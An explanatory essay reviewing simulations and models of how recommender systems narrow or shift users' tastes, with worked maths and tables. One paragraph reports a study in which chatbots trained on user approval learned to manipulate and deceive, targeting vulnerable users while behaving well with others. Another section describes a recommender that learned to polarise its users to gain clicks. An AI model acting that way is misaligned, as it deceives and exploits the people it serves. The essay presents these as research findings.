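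D can also be negative, which is odd for a measure of distance. For the penalised long-horizon system, with initial preferences as the baseline, it is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93. Its users were choosing items that suited their old preferences better than their current ones, and the objective rewarded the system for this. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would want a recommender that actively tries to keep people's preferences static, which is one reason they combine several baselines.

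D also does not distinguish simpler preferences from richer ones. A recommender could incur the same penalty for leading someone from pop to a complex taste in jazz as for leading them from jazz to chart music. The penalty is deliberately cautious, since any list of safe shifts will omit some harmless or beneficial changes. Carroll and colleagues (2024) later compared eight possible objectives for systems that can influence preferences, and found that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

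### Estimating preferences from past behaviour

A platform could not apply these penalties directly, because it can't see its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could use data that platforms do have, on what each user saw and picked, to learn how preferences change.

The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each under a mixture of recommenders, and used 7,500 of them to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Given a user's history, the model outputs a probability distribution over their next preference. The logit rule converts this into probabilities for each item in the next slate, and training adjusts the model until those probabilities fit the users' choices. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers take a slate from it, sample a choice from the model, add both to the history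 and repeat. They average many such runs to estimate how the new recommender would shift the population's preferences.

The model estimated preferences from histories outside its training data almost as well as a method that was given the true rules by which users changed. It also predicted the natural shifts under random recommendations fairly well, without training on data from a purely random recommender. The researchers trained a penalised recommender entirely on choices simulated by the model. When tested on the "real" users, this recommender scored 5.48 on engagement and 5.61 on initial preferences, close to the results of training on those users directly.

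The model was less accurate at estimating how bad a harmful recommender was. For the unpenalised long-horizon system, it estimated a score of 2.05 against the random baseline, when the true score was −1.09. A designer relying on that estimate would have concluded that the system's recommendations were mildly in line with users' natural tastes, when they actually went against them. The model still ranked the unpenalised systems below the penalised ones.

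The method must also be given the choice rule in advance because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, choices alone don't determine what someone wants. Carroll and colleagues note that different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices. When they gave the model a somewhat incorrect choice rule, its estimates were still good, but larger errors in the rule made the estimates worse. An incorrect rule also predicted choices less accurately, so a platform could compare several rules and keep the one that predicts choices best.

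### More predictable is not simpler

The simulation shows that Russell's mechanism can work when some preferences are easier to satisfy and a feed can move people towards them, but not how often those conditions hold. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which shifting preferences would benefit the recommender, and that real settings may not have this property. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

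The simulated users must pick something from every slate, which probably makes their preferences easier to shift than real people's. Moving a user from 130 to 270 degrees may involve showing them content they don't yet like, and a real person could close the app. The researchers suggest fixing this by adding a "none of these" option to each slate.

The users who reached 270 degrees were more predictable, but it's hard to argue that their preferences were simpler. A single angle describes a user's preference completely at both the start and the end, so the description gets no shorter. There are also no interactions between attributes for the user to lose. A preference at 270 degrees depends on only one of the plane's two coordinates, while one at 130 degrees depends on both, but this is only because of where the axes lie, and rotating them by 40 degrees would reverse it. The simulation can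 represent a change of direction, a fall in randomness and a population bunching together, but its users' preferences are too simple from the start for it to represent a loss of complexity.

The economic theory behind the simulation bears more directly on simplicity. In Bernheim and colleagues' model, a worldview can be "pure" or a weighted mixture of several pure ones. Moving from a mixture to a pure worldview is a kind of simplification, since the person ends up judging everything by one standard. Bernheim and colleagues show in their online appendix that when there are only two pure worldviews, the best worldview to adopt next, looking one step ahead, is always a pure one.

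They conjectured that people who give heavy weight to their current worldview would end up with a pure one more generally. Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, shows that this can fail. In one example, a person has two worldviews in equal measure and can choose a compromise, worth 0 under either, or one of two partisan options. Each partisan option is worth 1 under its own worldview and −3 under the other, so the balanced person values it at −1. If λ is the weight on the current worldview, converting to a pure worldview and taking its favourite option is worth

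(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ

The compromise is worth 0, so a person with λ above one half stays mixed indefinitely. (Carroll and colleagues set λ at 0.9, although their users differ in other ways.) But this result depends on exact ties. Liu also proves that if each option a person might choose has its highest value under only one worldview, any stable pattern of behaviour eventually leads to a pure worldview, though this may take a very long time.

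This theory doesn't involve a recommender. If it describes people at all, some of them would simplify their outlook without one, because it is comfortable to like what they are going to do anyway. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users also drifted towards one of the peaks when their recommendations were random, although they stayed more spread out. Attributing all of this narrowing to the recommender would therefore overstate its effect.

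### Two earlier simulations

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) reported a similar result before Carroll and colleagues did. Their paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news service whose recommender is trained only to predict the next click. Showing an article on a topic always increases a user's interest in that topic, and users who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer layer of training, in which they ran twenty recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best.

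With this extra layer, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. Selection over ten steps favoured recommenders whose earlier choices had happened to make users easier to predict, although none of them was planning ahead. A company does something similar when it runs several versions of its feed and keeps the best performer. Like repeated retraining, this can make a myopic system act as if it planned ahead. The effect appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation, and that their finding is about what speeds it up.

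The simulation also distinguishes between an audience that becomes easier to predict because individual users change and one that does so because unpredictable users leave. After a few hundred steps, the user base typically consisted of a single type of user. In a platform's total figures, this would look like a dramatic narrowing of taste, even if the remaining users had hardly changed.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender of political news. It recommends thirty posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing a post from the other side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, based on research which found that exposure to opposing views can entrench people.

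The recommender learned a three-stage strategy for partisan users. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions, then showed mostly right-wing posts, then switched to left-wing posts for the second half. The middle stage gets fewer clicks at first. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so each right-wing post gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average. But seeing right-wing posts can raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to as much as 75%, and at that level each later left-wing post gets 0.35 more clicks on average than it would have at the start. The recommender didn't use this strategy on the centrist user, because nothing it showed would change that user's clicking.

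Kasirzadeh and Evans's results bear on Freitas-Groff's doubt about whether the gain from changing people is large enough for an algorithm to detect. They compared their system with a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The alternative earned about as much reward, yet the learning algorithm arrived at the manipulative strategy every time they retrained it. A strategy therefore need not be much better than the alternatives for an algorithm to settle on it. The comparison is imperfect because the crude system also polarised its users somewhat, since about three of its ten random recommendations came from the opposing side. A small gain is also far easier to find in a simulation with five users and unlimited training than on a real platform.

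This simulation rewards the recommender for clicks, not for making users predictable. A user whose chance of clicking rises from 40% to 60% clicks 50% more often but is exactly as hard to predict as before. Russell's argument conflates clicks with predictability, as does Carroll and colleagues' simulation, in which users who choose less randomly yield more engagement by design. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) also ties the reward to change in opinion, without requiring users to become more predictable. In its mathematical model, recommendations that distort a user's opinion more also gain more clicks, so limiting the distortion reduces clicks.

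### Tests with language models and real platforms

Newer studies simulate users with language models instead of hand-written rules. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train chatbots to win approval from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify them and behave properly with everyone else, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender left the centrist alone. This is further evidence that optimising a system for a reward leads it to influence users in whatever ways raise that reward, but a manipulated user's approval doesn't show that their preferences have changed.

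Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, came closer to the original question. They simulated about 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys, each with a personality that a language model wrote from a real Amazon customer's history. In each of fifteen rounds, a recommender offered every shopper five items, the shopper picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the results. In most cases, the entropy of the recommended categories fell. The exception was a recommender called OneRec. For toys, the entropy of its lists at the finest category level stayed about 50% above its starting value throughout.

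The recommenders learned by imitating past choices, without reinforcement learning, so the narrowing did not require a system that plans to change its users. But Yang and colleagues measured the lists before the shoppers chose from them, so the result concerns the shoppers' options, not their preferences. Offering the shoppers the same products before and after the fifteen rounds would have tested whether their preferences had also changed.

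Even then, it's unclear how much we would learn about people from the answer. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that a language-model agent typically keeps nothing from one session to the next, and that nobody knows whether these agents develop lasting preferences as humans do. Yang and colleagues gave their shoppers a memory and had them revise their profiles every five rounds, while keeping the original profile as an anchor. The researchers' instructions therefore partly determine how far a shopper's tastes can drift.

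*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that manipulation is difficult for outsiders to establish on real platforms because almost all popular recommenders are proprietary. Companies' published work suggests that their recommenders optimize over shorter periods than the simulated ones. For example, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a recommender on the total reward from a session. Such a system benefits from changing a user's taste only if the change increases the reward before the session ends, unless repeated retraining extends that period.

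A longer horizon also may not reward narrower tastes. Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour on Pinterest that predicted a lasting rise in someone's activity, and deep engagement with diverse content was among the better predictors. This is a correlation, and people who are about to become keen users may explore more. But if engaging with diverse content does make people more active, a recommender trained to bring people back would do better by broadening what they look at. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users with the narrowest choices were the easiest to satisfy because the researchers set β that way, and the opposite may be true on Pinterest.

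Real data also make it hard again to tell whether the recommender has learned more about its users or the users themselves have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment and considers what happens when a platform temporarily shows people more of some category. If the recommender had underestimated their interest, their responses correct its estimate, and it keeps showing them more after the intervention ends. Their consumption then changes permanently, even though their tastes have not. Carroll and colleagues' method can account for this because it uses a record of every slate.

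## Mathematical models of tastes that move with exposure

In the Berkeley simulation, the recommender that shifted its users' tastes the most benefited from doing so. Tastes can also narrow in models where the recommender gains nothing from it or has no goal at all. In these models, researchers specify a rule for how one recommendation changes a person's preference, then calculate the effect of applying it repeatedly. They have borrowed several rules from psychology, which give different results.

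### A rule that reinforces likes and dislikes

In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern represent a person's preference p and an item q as lists of weights on attributes, such as genres. They calculate the match between the two, p · q, in the same way as matrix factorisation. After each recommendation, the preference becomes

p + η (p · q) q, rescaled to length one

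where η sets how impressionable the person is. If the person likes the item, the match is positive and their preference moves towards it. If they dislike the item, the match is negative and their preference moves away. The name for this is biased assimilation.

Suppose someone has a weight of 0.8 on jazz and 0.6 on pop, η is 0.5, and a recommender keeps showing them pure jazz, (1, 0). The match is 0.8, so the rule adds 0.4 to the jazz weight. That gives (1.2, 0.6), which rescales to (0.894, 0.447). The squared weights always add up to 1, so we can treat them as shares and calculate their entropy.

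| Times shown | Weights (jazz, pop) | Squared weights | Entropy | Effective number of genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800, 0.600 | 0.64, 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0.894, 0.447 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.949, 0.316 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 0.995, 0.098 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.06 |

This recommender has no objective, but one designed to maximize ratings would have little reason to behave differently. Dean and Morgenstern measure performance by regret, which is the total gap between the matches a recommender achieves and a perfect match of 1. Here the gaps are 0.20, 0.11, 0.05 and so on, and they add up to about 0.4 however long the recommender keeps showing jazz. Any item the person likes even slightly would also keep regret low, because the person adapts to it. If the system doesn't know what they like, it can show one item several times and switch to a contrasting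 one if the reactions are mostly negative. A recommender can therefore do well in this model while learning very little about people.

Exposure to disliked items also narrows tastes. Someone who starts at (−0.8, 0.6) dislikes jazz, and each jazz song makes them dislike it more. Their squared weights follow the same path as in the table, but the only preference they end up with is a dislike of jazz.

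Entropy falls in this example because the item is pure jazz. If the recommender repeated a song that was half jazz and half pop, the listener's entropy would rise from 0.65 to 0.68 after one showing and eventually to 0.69, the maximum for two genres. Under this rule, a person's taste takes on the mix of attributes in whatever they keep seeing and liking. It becomes simpler only if that mix has fewer attributes, or is less even, than the original taste.

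Across a population, the same process produces what Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. If each user repeatedly gets the item closest to their taste, everyone near an item converges on it, so with ten items, a thousand users end up with at most ten distinct tastes. Users then differ less from one another, and this can happen without polarisation. In the earlier research behind the rule, everyone saw the same content and the population split between two opposite poles.

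An individual's taste can also narrow without personalisation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each song a listener hears is pure jazz or pure pop. Each jazz song multiplies the ratio of their jazz weight to their pop weight by 1.5, and each pop song divides it by 1.5. The ratio wanders at random, with nothing pulling it back to the middle. After 100 songs, about 84% of people who started at (0.8, 0.6) have at least 90% of their squared weight on a single genre.

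### Recommendations that hold preferences still

Dean and Morgenstern also ask whether a recommender could keep people's tastes roughly unchanged. Repeatedly showing someone the available item closest to their taste doesn't achieve this, because their taste shifts towards the item unless the two already match exactly.

A balanced random mix can work. For the listener at (0.8, 0.6), a recommender could use one item that leans 20 degrees towards jazz and another that leans 20 degrees towards pop, each half the time. The pulls cancel out on average. In general, if the recommender shows item i with probability αᵢ, the person's original preference has to be the dominant eigenvector of

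Σ αᵢ qᵢ qᵢᵀ

which is the direction that the recommended items line up with best on average. Under some further conditions, the total departure from the original preference then grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations.

This works only if the catalogue is rich enough. No mix of pure jazz and pure pop could hold our listener's preference steady, because it would drift toward whichever genre was more frequent, and equal frequencies produce the random wandering described above. The proof also requires people to become less impressionable over time. Otherwise, each item keeps shifting the preference and it never settles.

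The recommender must also know the user's original preference, but every attempt to measure it changes it slightly. Dean and Morgenstern prove that, if the user's reactions contain no noise, reactions to a set of items covering all the attributes can distinguish the original preference from any other preference close to it. They leave the realistic case, where reactions are noisy, to future work.

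### Mere exposure, conditioning and adaptation

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that rules like these should start from psychological experiments. They turned three well-known effects into equations and simulated each one with several recommenders.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In the model, a preference moves a fixed fraction γ of the way towards whatever the person sees, whether or not they like it:

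p + γ (q − p)

In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people repeatedly saw pictures of made-up products. Each extra exposure raised their rating of a product's proportions by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

Mere exposure and biased assimilation can predict opposite effects from the same feed. With γ at 0.1, the jazz-hater at (−0.8, 0.6) would like jazz slightly after six jazz songs under mere exposure, but would hate it more with each song under biased assimilation. The two rules also differ on the coin-toss feed. Under mere exposure, a preference is a weighted average of what the person has seen, so random jazz and pop would keep the listener close to an even mix.

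In the simulations, mere exposure made preferences converge when the recommender repeated one item or always chose the item with the highest predicted rating. When the recommender chose partly at random, preferences kept changing.

In the model of operant conditioning, a person's preference moves towards an item that is better than their recent experience led them to expect, and towards its opposite if the item is worse. A recommender that always picks the highest-rated item sets off a cycle. The person enjoys an item more than they expected, so they like it more and the recommender repeats it. Their expectations rise, and eventually a slight disappointment weakens their liking. Because their expectations were formed when they were enthusiastic, later ratings fall even further short of them, until the person is bored and has almost no preferences left. Once their expectations are low enough,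 something else surprises them and the cycle starts again.

Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such oscillations in the psychological literature, and suggested that either the model is wrong or nobody has studied people under this kind of repeated stimulus. If the oscillations do occur, a before-and-after comparison could give very different results depending on when the researchers measured.

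Hedonic adaptation is the tendency for changes in happiness to fade. In the model, preferences drift back to a fixed personal starting point b, regardless of what the recommender shows:

p + γ (b − p)

The evidence comes from experiments in which people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it, and their enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three short viewings. These results fit the equation only loosely, because they show people tiring of a particular thing rather than a taste returning to where it began.

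Curmei and colleagues also show why varied consumption is weak evidence of varied preferences. When preferences are fixed, choosing items with the softmax rule gives the best possible trade-off between engagement and the entropy of consumption. Under mere exposure, a recommender that offered users only items in the direction their preferences were already moving did better on both, because it moved their preferences through the space of items faster. A user of such a system might consume every genre in the catalogue over a year, yet at any given moment mostly want whatever the recommender had just shown them.

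### Preference amplification at Facebook

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, modelled a recommender based on matrix factorisation. The system gives each item a score for each user and converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. A score of zero means 50%. The model then assumes that people are always slightly more decided than the system predicts:

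true chance = predicted chance + sensitivity × room left × drift

For a positive score, the room left is the distance from the predicted chance to 100%. The drift for a score s is 2.33 s exp(−s²), which is largest for moderate scores because firm opinions are harder to change. Negative scores work the same way in reverse.

Suppose an item has a score of 0.5 and the user's sensitivity is 0.5. The system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like the item, but the true chance is 79%. If the system corrects its prediction to 79%, the true chance rises to 85%, so the prediction is too low again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, provided the items vary along every dimension, this process stops only for a user with no preferences at all. For any other user, the overall size of the weights that represent their preferences increases at every step. If the items' features are also uncorrelated,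 every score moves further from zero and none changes sign.

In simulations with artificial items and with real film and song ratings, a user's chance of liking an item moved towards either 100% or 0%. The recommender also concentrated on the items most similar to the user's initial tastes, and did so faster when it chose less randomly. Even when only 0.1% of items belonged to a problematic category, a user with some initial interest in them saw more and more of them, because similar but acceptable items led the user towards them.

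*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a blog post by Facebook researchers, illustrates the idea with a user who likes green and blue items, sees more of both, and drifts towards blue alone. But if every score keeps its sign, the user's liking for green grows, and green disappears from the feed only because blue scores higher. The selection they see narrows, and their preferences become more predictable, much as they would if the "temperature" of their choices fell, but they still like the same set of items as before.

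The model also makes the true chance of liking an item depend directly on the system's score for it. Curmei and colleagues object that this may get the causation wrong, because people see recommendations, not the scores behind them. A score that the recommender never acted on should therefore affect nobody.

Slowing the system's learning reduced amplification in the simulations. The researchers couldn't change the learning rate of Facebook's live video recommender, so they tried something simpler. They identified users for whom videos with borderline nudity made up over 25% of what they saw in a week, and multiplied those videos' scores by 0.1. Over three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group, treated users saw progressively less of this material than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

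This suggests that the recommender had been showing these users more borderline videos than suited them. It isn't evidence that their tastes had changed, because the recommender may have overestimated an interest that stayed the same.

### Exploration and information cocoons

The recommender in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* treats preferences as fixed, so its choices can't be aimed at changing them. It learns from each rating and chooses items by a softmax rule with an adjustable balance between exploitation (recommending what seems best so far) and exploration (trying other things). Its users follow the mere-exposure rule but become less sensitive over time, because early experiences tend to affect preferences most. If sensitivity falls in proportion to 1/(t + 1), a person's preference is the average of their original taste and everything the system has shown them.

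The balance between exploration and exploitation considerably affects users' long-run preferences. Algorithms that exploit more can polarise users, because they show a narrower range of items and users' tastes shift towards what they see. Under certain conditions, the recommender still learns the population's preferences correctly, even though it wrongly assumes that its recommendations don't change them. A recommender's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it has left users' tastes unchanged.

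*How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, Tsinghua University, 2023) describes a related model based on more than 500 million records of video viewing and news reading. The model has three states: diversification, a partial "information cocoon" and a deep one. People in a cocoon see a restricted range of topics. Matching new content to what people have already seen and learning from their positive feedback push them towards a cocoon, while negative feedback and random exploration push them away from it. The model predicts the points at which people tip from one state to another.

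The large dataset makes this more realistic than a toy model, but "cocoon" here describes the information that reaches people, not their preferences. Yong Li, who led the research, says the main sign of a cocoon is that the information available to the user becomes more alike. Li also recommends that users give a thumbs-down to content they would normally approve of. Someone who does that to escape a cocoon presumably still wants more variety than the feed provides.

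### Genres that people learn to like slowly

A recommender can also narrow tastes by stopping new ones from developing. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Samsun Knight describes a model in which people enjoy a style more as they get to know it, then eventually tire of it. Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, imagines an algorithm controlling all music discovery in 1978. It tests early hip-hop on disco and funk fans, who don't engage with it, so the algorithm stops recommending it before they have heard enough to like it.

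As an invented example, suppose listeners' enjoyment of familiar music stays at 5 a month, while their enjoyment of a new genre is 2, 3, 6, 8 and 8 over five months. After two months, the new genre has given them a total of 5, compared with 10 for familiar music. After five months, the totals are 27 and 25. A two-month test would therefore lead to the wrong decision, even though it measured people's current reactions correctly.

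In Knight's model, this failure has two causes. A myopic platform may understand how familiarity works but evaluate its recommendations over weeks or months, when tastes develop over years. Other platforms treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality and don't realise that their own past recommendations affected it. Their predictions can become extremely accurate as long as they keep behaving in the same way, because they never collect the evidence that would prove them wrong.

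According to *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026), the second kind's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero. This kind can also get stuck alternating between two poor choices, playing a good item until people are sick of it and a worse one just often enough to confirm that it is worse. It never learns that resting the good item would restore people's enjoyment.

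Over 1,000 simulated trials, moderate prediction errors improved long-run enjoyment by exposing users to unfamiliar items and giving them a break from overplayed ones, but too much randomness reduced enjoyment again. The benefit was clearer with three or more items, because an accurate system could permanently miss a new item that the user might like.

The model is entirely theoretical, and testing it properly would take years. The hip-hop example also depends on one algorithm controlling everything people hear. But Knight recounts that hip-hop grew out of block parties in the Bronx while black radio stations avoided it. People still go to parties, where they can hear music that a recommender didn't choose.

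The listeners in this model can keep every taste they already had. They are worse off only compared with a baseline in which they heard the new genre often enough to like it. A study that compared the same people's preferences before and after using a recommender would not detect this.

### What holds narrowing back

Exploration is the most obvious protection, but its effect depends on how people react to what they see. A varied feed keeps tastes varied under mere exposure, but under biased assimilation even an evenly random feed can leave people with one dominant genre. Dean and Morgenstern's remedy requires variety balanced around each person's existing taste. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines a user as saturated when further novelty or diversity no longer benefits them, and argues that this point differs from person to person. If so, a single level of exploration would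 give some people too little variety and others too much.

Satiation works against reinforcement, since people who tire of what they keep seeing have a reason to want something else. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) describes the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's theory that pleasure first rises and then falls as something becomes more familiar. It also describes a model of repeat consumption in which people return to a new item for a while, grow tired of it and drop it. But Knight's listeners get tired too, and their recommender still fails to offer them anything new. Satiation counters reinforcement only if the recommender responds correctly to boredom or bored people look for something new themselves. The models by Dean and Morgenstern and by Curmei and colleagues leave out the second possibility, because the people in them take whatever the recommender selects.

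The models also fix the list of attributes in advance. A preference can narrow until it depends on one attribute, or spread across them all, but it can't acquire a new one. Someone who learns to tell bebop from hard bop, and starts to care about the difference, has gained an attribute that the models can't represent. The modeled preferences also can't develop interactions, such as liking trumpets only in ballads. The models may exaggerate simplification, because they leave out some of the ways exposure makes tastes richer.

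Most of these models also hold the items fixed, which may bias the results in the other direction. In *User-Creator Feature Dynamics in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues let creators change their work to get more recommendations while users' tastes move with what they see. They prove that such a system will polarise and lose diversity.

Influences from outside the feed may matter most. Friends, radio and a person's settled character can all pull a preference back, and the hedonic adaptation equation represents this simply. Suppose our listener hears only pure jazz. At the rates used in Curmei and colleagues' simulations, mere exposure moves their preference towards pure jazz at 0.1 per step, while other influences pull it back towards (0.8, 0.6) at 0.01. The preference settles ten elevenths of the way to pure jazz, with an entropy of 0.02. If the two rates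 were equal, it would stop halfway, with an entropy of 0.33. If the outside pull were ten times stronger than the feed's, entropy would fall only from 0.65 to 0.62.

The outside pull also determines how long the change lasts. At a rate of 0.01, half of the shift would disappear within 69 steps after the jazz stops, though a step isn't defined in the model and could be a song or a week. Curmei and colleagues chose their rates for illustration and left estimating them from real users' behaviour to future work.

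## Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Most of the models so far use invented users, but Barlacchi and colleagues built a simulation around real records. They used the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers between 2018 and 2020, and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm between 2006 and 2008. The Amazon data cover 1,448 product categories, such as coffee, and the Last.fm data cover 9,254 artists.

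### How the simulation works

The researchers train and test a recommender on the first six months of real data, then simulate the next 24 months. Each day, every simulated user makes as many choices as the real person made that day, but the simulation determines what they choose. At the end of each month, the researchers retrain the recommender on the new choices. They run this process with eight different algorithms.

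The adoption rate is the probability that a user picks from the recommender's list of twenty items. The researchers tried rates of 0 (no influence from the recommender), 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 (every choice comes from its list).

When users don't follow the recommender, they choose from a set of candidates. Of these, 40% are the items most popular with everyone that month, 40% are the user's own past favourites, and 20% are random items the user has never tried. The idea of limiting users to items they know about comes from an earlier simulation by Hazrati, Elahi and Ricci (2020), which found that users' awareness of the catalogue greatly affects how diverse their choices are. The user picks a candidate by the softmax rule, with values given by

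V = c + G ln(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise

Here s is the item's popularity among all users, G is the Gini coefficient of the user's past choices, and λ sets a small bonus for rare items. The term c is the user's average number of interactions. It is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the choice.

The formula has no term for a particular user's taste, which enters only through the candidates drawn from the user's own history. It also creates a feedback loop, because popularity counts for more when G is higher. At a temperature of 1, and ignoring the last two terms, a user with a Gini of 0.2 is 1.6 times as likely to choose an item as one that is a tenth as popular, and a user with a Gini of 0.5 is 3.2 times as likely. As users' consumption becomes less even, they become more likely to choose popular items, even if they never see a recommendation.

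### The diversity paradox

Barlacchi and colleagues wanted to re-examine the "diversity paradox", the finding that recommenders can make each person's consumption more varied but the whole population's less varied. The finding goes back to Fleder and Hosanagar's *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009).

The simplest model has two products, white and black. Without recommendations, customers choose white with probability 0.7. A recommender suggests whichever product has sold more, and customers accept the suggestion half the time. The next customer therefore buys white with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.85 when white is ahead, and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 when black is ahead. White's market share eventually settles at 85% in about 73% of runs. In the rest, early luck gives black a lasting lead and white settles at 35%, even though customers would still choose white 70% of the time on their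 own.

Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 consumers and 50 products as points on a map. Each consumer preferred nearby products but didn't know about all the products. A recommendation made a consumer permanently aware of a product and briefly more likely to buy it. One recommender suggested whatever was most popular among similar consumers. The other did the same but gave less weight to products that were popular overall.

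| | No recommender | Standard recommender | Recommender that discounts popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Gini | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products each person knows about | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products each person buys | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

Both recommenders introduced people to more products and concentrated total sales, but only the second led people to buy a wider range. For purchases, then, the paradox depends on the algorithm. It also depends on the baseline, because a list of the five best-selling products produced a collective Gini of 0.85, and replacing such a list with either recommender would make sales more diverse.

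In *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (2009), the blogger Tom Slee adapted this model to show how the two trends can coexist. He picked out two runs with 48 customers. Customers tried an average of 3.5 products each when recommendations drew on everyone's choices, compared with 2.4 when recommendations drew on only one other person's. But the collective Gini was also higher in the first run, at 0.79 against 0.52, and one product received more than 1,500 of the 3,600 choices. Slee compares the first group to people who can all see further because they are on the same tall hill.

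In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar found the same paradox outside simulations, in a randomised experiment on a retail site.

### Two ways of reading the results

Barlacchi and colleagues first compared results across adoption rates at the end of the two years. On Last.fm, the individual Gini was much lower at higher adoption rates under all eight algorithms, meaning people spread their listening more evenly. On Amazon the differences were small, and under some algorithms the Gini rose slightly at intermediate adoption rates and fell again at higher ones.

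On Amazon, the collective Gini generally rose with adoption. The algorithm SpectralCF, which analyses the whole network of users and items, raised it from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. This is probably because SpectralCF recommended very little of the catalogue. In tests before the simulation, its recommendations covered under 2% of the Amazon items, or about 25 categories. If everyone bought evenly from only 25 of the 1,448 categories, the collective Gini would be 0.98.

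The two other algorithms with steep increases covered 4% and 7% of the catalogue, while the remaining five covered at least 39%. On Last.fm, where SpectralCF covered 57% of the artists, adoption made much less difference to the collective Gini. Much of the concentration on Amazon therefore seems to come from particular algorithms that recommend the same few products to everyone.

The researchers then fixed the adoption rate and followed users from month to month. On both datasets, the individual Gini rose throughout the simulation at every adoption rate. It started lower when adoption was higher, but then rose along a similar path. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory" and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes.

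This reverses the main finding of an earlier paper by most of the same researchers. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that the feedback loop increases individual diversity, but it used only the Amazon data and compared diversity only at the end of the run.

### Does the recommender cause the decline?

Individual diversity also falls at zero adoption, when nobody follows the recommender's suggestions, so the recommender can't be causing that decline. This is a serious problem for the new conclusion, because whatever does cause the decline presumably also operates when people follow some recommendations.

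Zero adoption is the natural baseline, and the recommender's effect is the difference between that curve and the others. On Last.fm in particular, this difference points towards more even consumption. The comparison at the end of the run is therefore better evidence about the recommender than the trend over time, although Barlacchi and colleagues consider that comparison misleading. In a simulation in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar similarly found that users consume increasingly similar items over time even without recommendations, and that recommendations reduce this effect.

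The rule for autonomous choices could explain part of the decline at zero adoption. It keeps offering users their old favourites and popular items, and popularity has a stronger effect as their consumption becomes less even. Real people also return to favourites and follow the crowd, but the 40–40–20 split is an assumption. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera criticise the common practice of giving all simulated users the same choice model. Barlacchi and colleagues partly avoid this by setting each user's temperature based on how quickly the real person tried new things.

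But the autonomous rule can't fully explain the increase, because the Gini also rises at full adoption, when users never apply the rule. The Gini may also rise simply because users' histories grow. The paper defines a user's Gini over their whole consumption history, and the simulation adds each new choice to one growing dataset. Barlacchi and colleagues don't state whether the monthly figures use the whole history or only that month's choices, but these definitions suggest the whole history.

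If so, the Gini can rise even when people's behaviour stays the same. For example, a shopper might make two purchases every month, coffee and something from a category they have never bought before.

| Months | Coffee purchases | Other categories, bought once each | Gini | Effective number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.42 | 6.9 |
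| 24 | 24 | 24 | 0.46 | 9.8 |

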